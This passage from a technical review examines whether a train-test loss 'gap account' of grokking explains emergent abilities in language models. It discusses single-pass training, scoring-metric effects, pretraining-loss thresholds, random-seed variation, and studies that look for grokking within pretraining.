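The method depends on knowing which circuit comes before the ability. Researchers already knew this for copying when Howe began, but nobody has identified a precursor for most abilities that developers would like to forecast. A loss curve has the advantage of not requiring this knowledge. The trap language shows that anyone using the method must also know what else the precursor might be useful for.

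Forecasters also need models in which the ability cannot form. Training these takes little compute when they are two-layer transformers, and Howe ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card. A company training a very large model usually has one run and no second version that is prevented from learning the ability. Howe suggests making such versions by removing the training data that the ability needs or by limiting the architecture, but has not tried this on a large model.

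Howe, Xu and Golwala each published as a sole author, so independent replication matters more than usual. Howe's work has stronger safeguards than the other two because the predictions were fixed before the tests and the failed ones are listed, including several of Howe's own. But the predictions are recorded in Howe's own code repository, not with a third party. The blind tests also cover only one ability in very small models, and that ability emerged in 25 runs.

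## Does the account extend to emergent abilities in language models?

According to the gap account, emergent abilities are a form of grokking, so the gap should have the same shape in both. Most language models are a problem for this idea because developers have so much training text that they use most of it only once. A model that never trains on the same example twice has almost no gap between training and test loss.

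### Why a single pass leaves no gap

At step t, a model's weights θₜ depend only on the batches of text it has already trained on. The next batch, Bₜ, is as new to the model as a test set would be. If the training and test text come from the same source, then on average

loss of θₜ on Bₜ = test loss of θₜ

Training programs normally record the loss on a batch before using that batch to update the weights, so the recorded training loss is an estimate of the test loss. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) concludes that the average loss over the last few batches roughly equals the test loss, and that a separate validation set is not crucial. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) argues that ordinary training with one pass over the data minimises the expected test loss itself.

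The remaining gap is noise. Suppose the loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and each batch contains 512 texts. The batch average then has a random error of about 0.022 nats. The gap account uses the absolute value, which turns this error into a positive gap of about 0.018 nats on average, even though the model is not overfitting.

Smoothing can also produce a false peak in the gap. If the loss falls by 1 nat over 50 steps and the plotted training curve averages the last 100 batches, that curve is still 0.75 nats above the test loss when the fall ends. The absolute gap rises, then shrinks as the old batches drop out of the average. This rise and fall looks like the shape the account describes, but it only reflects a drop that has already happened.

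The gap between training and test loss returns when developers repeat their data many times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that models trained on fewer unique tokens for more epochs had lower training loss because they overfitted, so it compared models by held-out loss. A few repetitions may do little harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss kept falling with 4 repetitions, but with 128 it rose in models trained mostly on ordinary next-token prediction.

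A widening gap does not necessarily mean that a model's abilities are getting worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports models whose validation loss rose while their benchmark scores kept improving. Suppose a model's loss on the correct answer to a question rises from 2 to 2.5 nats, while its loss on the wrong answer rises from 3 to 4.5. Both answers become less probable, but the correct answer's advantage grows from 1 nat to 2, an improvement that someone waiting for the gap to close would miss.

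### Sudden learning without a gap

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues tested whether sudden learning still happens when a network has unlimited fresh data. They trained small transformers on three tasks, once with new examples generated at every step and once with a small fixed training set.

| Task | Fresh examples | Fixed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Add two five-digit numbers | training and test loss coincide, with several sudden drops | 700 examples: the losses separate, and the test loss drops late |
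| Continue a repeated sequence | losses coincide, with a sharp drop | 512 examples: clear grokking |
| Find the one symbol numbered 10 or higher | losses coincide, with a sharp drop | 512 examples: clear grokking |

An abrupt improvement can therefore occur without a gap between training and test loss. In the second task, the loss dropped sharply when the network formed induction heads, the copying circuit whose appearance Howe forecast from an internal precursor. The network trained on fresh data, so its training and test losses fell together.

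The addition task also shows how an average can hide a sudden change. The network learned the six digits of the answer at different times, and most of these changes were visible as bumps in the overall loss. The change at around step 270 was not visible because it overlapped with the end of an earlier drop.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that learning is sudden because the parts of a circuit are useful only in combination. Suppose a circuit has two parts with strengths a and b, and its benefit is a × b. A small increase in a then adds 50 times as much benefit when both strengths are 0.5 as when both are 0.01. Each part therefore grows faster as the other gets stronger, whether or not the training data repeats. They present this as speculation, but it fits their results better than the gap account does. On their view, grokking occurs when limited data and regularisation accompany such a transition,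 so the evidence fits better with calling grokking a special case of emergence during training than with calling emergence a form of grokking.

### Mixing addition with memorisation

The best evidence for a link between grokking and emergence over scale comes from Huang and colleagues. They trained transformers simultaneously on addition modulo 113 and on subtraction with random answers, which a network can only memorise. The training data had 3,000 addition examples and between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction examples, with the plus and minus signs distinguishing the two tasks. The networks ranged from one layer with a hidden size of 64 to eight layers with a hidden size of 1,024.

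Small networks can learn addition from 3,000 examples when it is their only task. When the random subtraction data was added, validation accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large. Changing the amount of subtraction data had little effect on the network size required.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to competition between memorising and generalising. A network that has memorised only addition can use smaller weights if it switches to the rule. The random answers have no rule, so a network must keep memorising them, and only a large one has enough spare capacity to develop the addition circuit as well. To test this, they divided the feed-forward layers, where much of the memorising seems to happen, into one part for each task. Addition then emerged in smaller networks. They suggest that language models learn a similar mixture, since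 they have to store many facts while learning general skills such as reasoning.

The experiment shows that a task which small networks can learn when trained on it alone may look like an emergent ability when it is part of a mixture. It is weaker evidence of how sharp the emergence is, because Huang and colleagues ran each setting three times and reported the best validation accuracy. If 30% of runs at some size succeed, the best of three will succeed 66% of the time, so the plotted curve can rise well before a typical run would succeed.

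The transition also seems to lie near the top of the range they tested. Ignoring embeddings, a transformer's parameter count grows with its number of layers and the square of its hidden size, which makes the largest network about 2,048 times as big as the smallest. If the factor of 1,570 is relative to the smallest network, the experiments covered little of the range beyond the transition.

The published results for these runs give only final accuracy against model size, with no gap curves, but the final gap can be partly inferred. A network that has memorised its addition examples but learned nothing about unseen ones has a gap of at least about ln 113 = 4.73 nats, while one that has learned the rule has a gap near zero. The final gap on addition would therefore be high for small networks and low for large ones. This is a difference between finished models, whereas the gap account describes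 a rise and fall within one run.

Combining the two tasks would make even this difference harder to see. No network can predict random answers it has never seen, so the test loss on subtraction cannot fall below 4.73 nats on average. If half the test set were unseen subtraction problems, the overall gap would still be about 2.4 nats or more after the network had mastered addition.

It is also unclear how far the mechanism carries over to larger models. Huang and colleagues trained their networks repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, and acknowledge that they studied only algorithmic tasks.

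### Does the choice of score create the jump?

Some sudden abilities may result from the way researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, consider a task in which a model must get L tokens right. If each token has the same loss and errors are independent, then

accuracy = p^L = e^(−L × loss per token)

where p is the probability of getting one token right. The table gives the result for a five-token answer.

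| Loss per token (nats) | Tokens right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 of 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 of 5 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 4.1 of 5 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 of 5 | 61% |
| 0.02 | 4.9 of 5 | 90% |

The number of correct tokens rises from the start, but the share of fully correct answers stays low for longer and then climbs steeply. A small test set exaggerates the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.7% has about an even chance of getting all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test, which would make the ability look absent.

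Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, performance jumped when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when it was measured by the number of edits needed to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance.

They also examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scores: whether the whole answer matched exactly, or whether the correct option had the highest probability. When they rescored multiple-choice tasks for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

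Where this explanation holds, the loss improves steadily, so there is no sudden event for the gap to predict. The jump comes from converting the loss into a score, much as an accuracy threshold produced apparent grokking in Levi and colleagues' linear models. A forecaster could still extrapolate the loss to calculate when the score will rise, but that uses the level of the loss, not the gap.

The argument doesn't remove the practical problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that users often care about the score that jumps, since an answer with four correct digits out of five is usually still wrong. It also warns that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the ability emerge.

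The original evidence included cross-entropy as well as accuracy. Wei and colleagues reported that cross-entropy improved even in models whose error rate was still close to 100%. But on several tasks they also saw an "elbow" at the point of emergence, where cross-entropy started to improve faster. The scoring argument alone would not explain this elbow.

Researchers have since mostly settled on a mixed answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses of individual examples. Zhao adds that averaging easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold, and recommends checking claims of emergence at each difficulty level separately and with different prompts.

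### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

A different proposal uses pretraining loss, the average error at predicting the next token of the training text, in place of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions. All the models had the same architecture, tokeniser and mixture of English and Chinese training text.

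On eight of the twelve datasets, performance improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, two exam benchmarks and two sets of math word problems, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. In the three largest training runs, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters performed about the same at a given loss.

Loss falls throughout training, so any event in a single run will coincide with some loss value. A value shared across runs of different model sizes is better evidence of a real relationship, although only three large runs support it here. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes performance as improving abruptly below the threshold. Du and colleagues themselves say it climbs gradually, so the threshold marks a bend in the curve more than a jump.

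They also replied to the scoring argument. The bend remained when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but it was still no better than guessing. On a question with four equally likely options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Smooth improvement in a continuous score is therefore not always progress on the task, because a model can halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers.

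The loss threshold concerns the level of the training loss, not its distance from the test loss, so it is not evidence that the gap predicts emergent abilities. Du and colleagues mention grokking as a possible parallel, but note that language models usually underfit their training text overall. They suggest that a model might already fit some patterns, such as addition, while still fitting the rest poorly, which the gap between overall training and test loss could not show.

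Using the threshold as a forecast is also difficult. Someone has to find it first by training models that cross it. The value depends on the tokeniser and the training text, so 2.2 is not a general constant. Small errors in it can matter a great deal for forecasts over scale. In Du and colleagues' formula, the loss approaches a floor L∞ as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N₀ and α are constants. If α is 0.1, a model must be 2.6 times as large to reach a loss 0.50 nats above the floor as to reach one 0.55 nats above it. Estimating the threshold at 0.55 nats above the floor when it is actually 0.50 would therefore make the predicted model size too small by a factor of 2.6.

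### When the random seed decides

Random variation between training runs is another possible explanation for sudden jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of runs that had not. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size.

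Suppose training runs at five model sizes succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and that successful runs score 90% on the test while failed runs score zero. The average score rises smoothly, from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one model per size might get scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With different random seeds, the jump could appear at another size.

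The two clusters remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. This limits the scoring argument, because individual models did differ in whether they had learned the skill. The results also challenge the idea that an ability becomes available only at the size where it first shows up. Some runs succeeded with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, but most runs did not succeed until the models were larger.

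A similar pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 500 million parameters. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, the researchers reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25% or more on the same mixture. The jump came largely from learning the answer format, and resetting two layers is only a rough substitute for training from scratch.

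Testing the gap account over scale would therefore require many seeds per size, which the account's comparison of a "small" and a "large" network did not have. To be useful, a gap measure would have to distinguish successful runs from failed ones at a fixed size before the ability appeared, and none of these studies of scale tested such a measure.

### Looking for grokking inside pretraining

Averaging the loss over all text could hide grokking if a model learned different kinds of text at different times. Suppose the training text contains 100 equally large groups, each of which has a gap of 4 nats between training and test loss for a tenth of the run and no gap otherwise. If these periods are evenly staggered, ten groups have a gap at any moment, so the overall gap stays at 0.4 nats even though each group's gap rises and falls.

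In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for such a pattern in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on most of its text about once. They used ten checkpoints and data from mathematics, code, common sense and science. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions and recorded when the model began to answer the questions consistently.

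Li and colleagues did not find a single transition from memorising to generalising across the whole model. Within matched groups, however, benchmark performance rose after the training loss had levelled off, and groups memorised later tended to have longer delays. They call this "local grokking".

Unlike ordinary grokking, this comparison involves two different tasks, next-token prediction for the training loss and question answering for the benchmarks, so a delay could reflect the difference between them. Another difference is that the model's loss on a text can become low before it has trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation, so "memorised" is a doubtful label.

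Li and colleagues also compared loss with measurements from inside OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They measured how much the sequence of chosen experts, called the pathway, differed between texts. They then correlated this distance and the losses with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints.

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Science |
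|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between pathways | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

A loss that tracked ability well would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, and neither loss has one consistently. But the table uses very few checkpoints, because Li and colleagues included only those after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Their rank correlations for mathematics match the values that four checkpoints could give if two were tied in accuracy. In that case, a perfect ordering apart from the tie would arise by chance one time in twelve. The validation texts also came from different collections than the training texts, so the difference between the two losses would not be a clean measure of the generalisation gap.

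### Grammar the model has and hasn't seen

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise Li and colleagues for fine-tuning the checkpoints before testing them, because this makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delays. They also object that Li and colleagues define grokking from the training loss without a validation split. Muckatira and colleagues create a substitute for that split in their own study.

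They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In each sentence, they identified the phrase that determines whether it is grammatical, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". They called a pair exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise. A model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

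For five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on unexposed pairs. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced delays as long. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences in a pair generally rose over the same period, so the improvement did not come from the pass mark alone. The overall training loss meanwhile fell smoothly and did not show when the models learned each kind of grammar.

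Of these studies, this result comes closest to the gap account's idea in ordinary language-model training. A difference between familiar and unfamiliar examples appears and later narrows, separately for each skill. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that developers could use such transitions to decide when to change the training data, but they did not test whether the height or shape of the difference predicts when it will close.

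The result is also weaker evidence than a controlled split would give. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which could make the exposed pairs easier even without memorisation. Random splits don't control for this. A pair counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the model had learned to judge the pair correctly. Removing randomly chosen phrases from the training text would be a better test.

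The five kinds of grammar are also a selected group. The benchmark has 67 datasets, and Muckatira and colleagues excluded 46 because the models learned them too early or never learned them well. Further checks left six, and they dropped one of these from the main analysis because it showed no delay. Only this last step required a delay, but the results still cannot show how common delays are across grammar as a whole.

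### How common is grokking in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is an edge case with little direct relevance to training large models. They report that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, and that the effect usually weakens as the dataset grows. Their argument fits the single-pass calculation and Nanda and colleagues' experiments, in which more fresh data removed the delay but not the sudden learning.

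The two pretraining studies don't clearly contradict them, because the disagreement is partly about what counts as grokking. Li and colleagues had to change the definition of grokking to find it, and Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue. Both found delays within parts of the data, but neither found anything like the long period in Power and colleagues' division run when training accuracy was near perfect and test accuracy was near chance.

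Jeffares and van der Schaar still think grokking is worth studying as a test case for broader theories. They cite work showing that some qualities, such as performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, can keep improving after ordinary validation performance levels off. A gap calculated from ordinary validation loss would also miss those improvements, because the validation set lacks the examples that reveal them.
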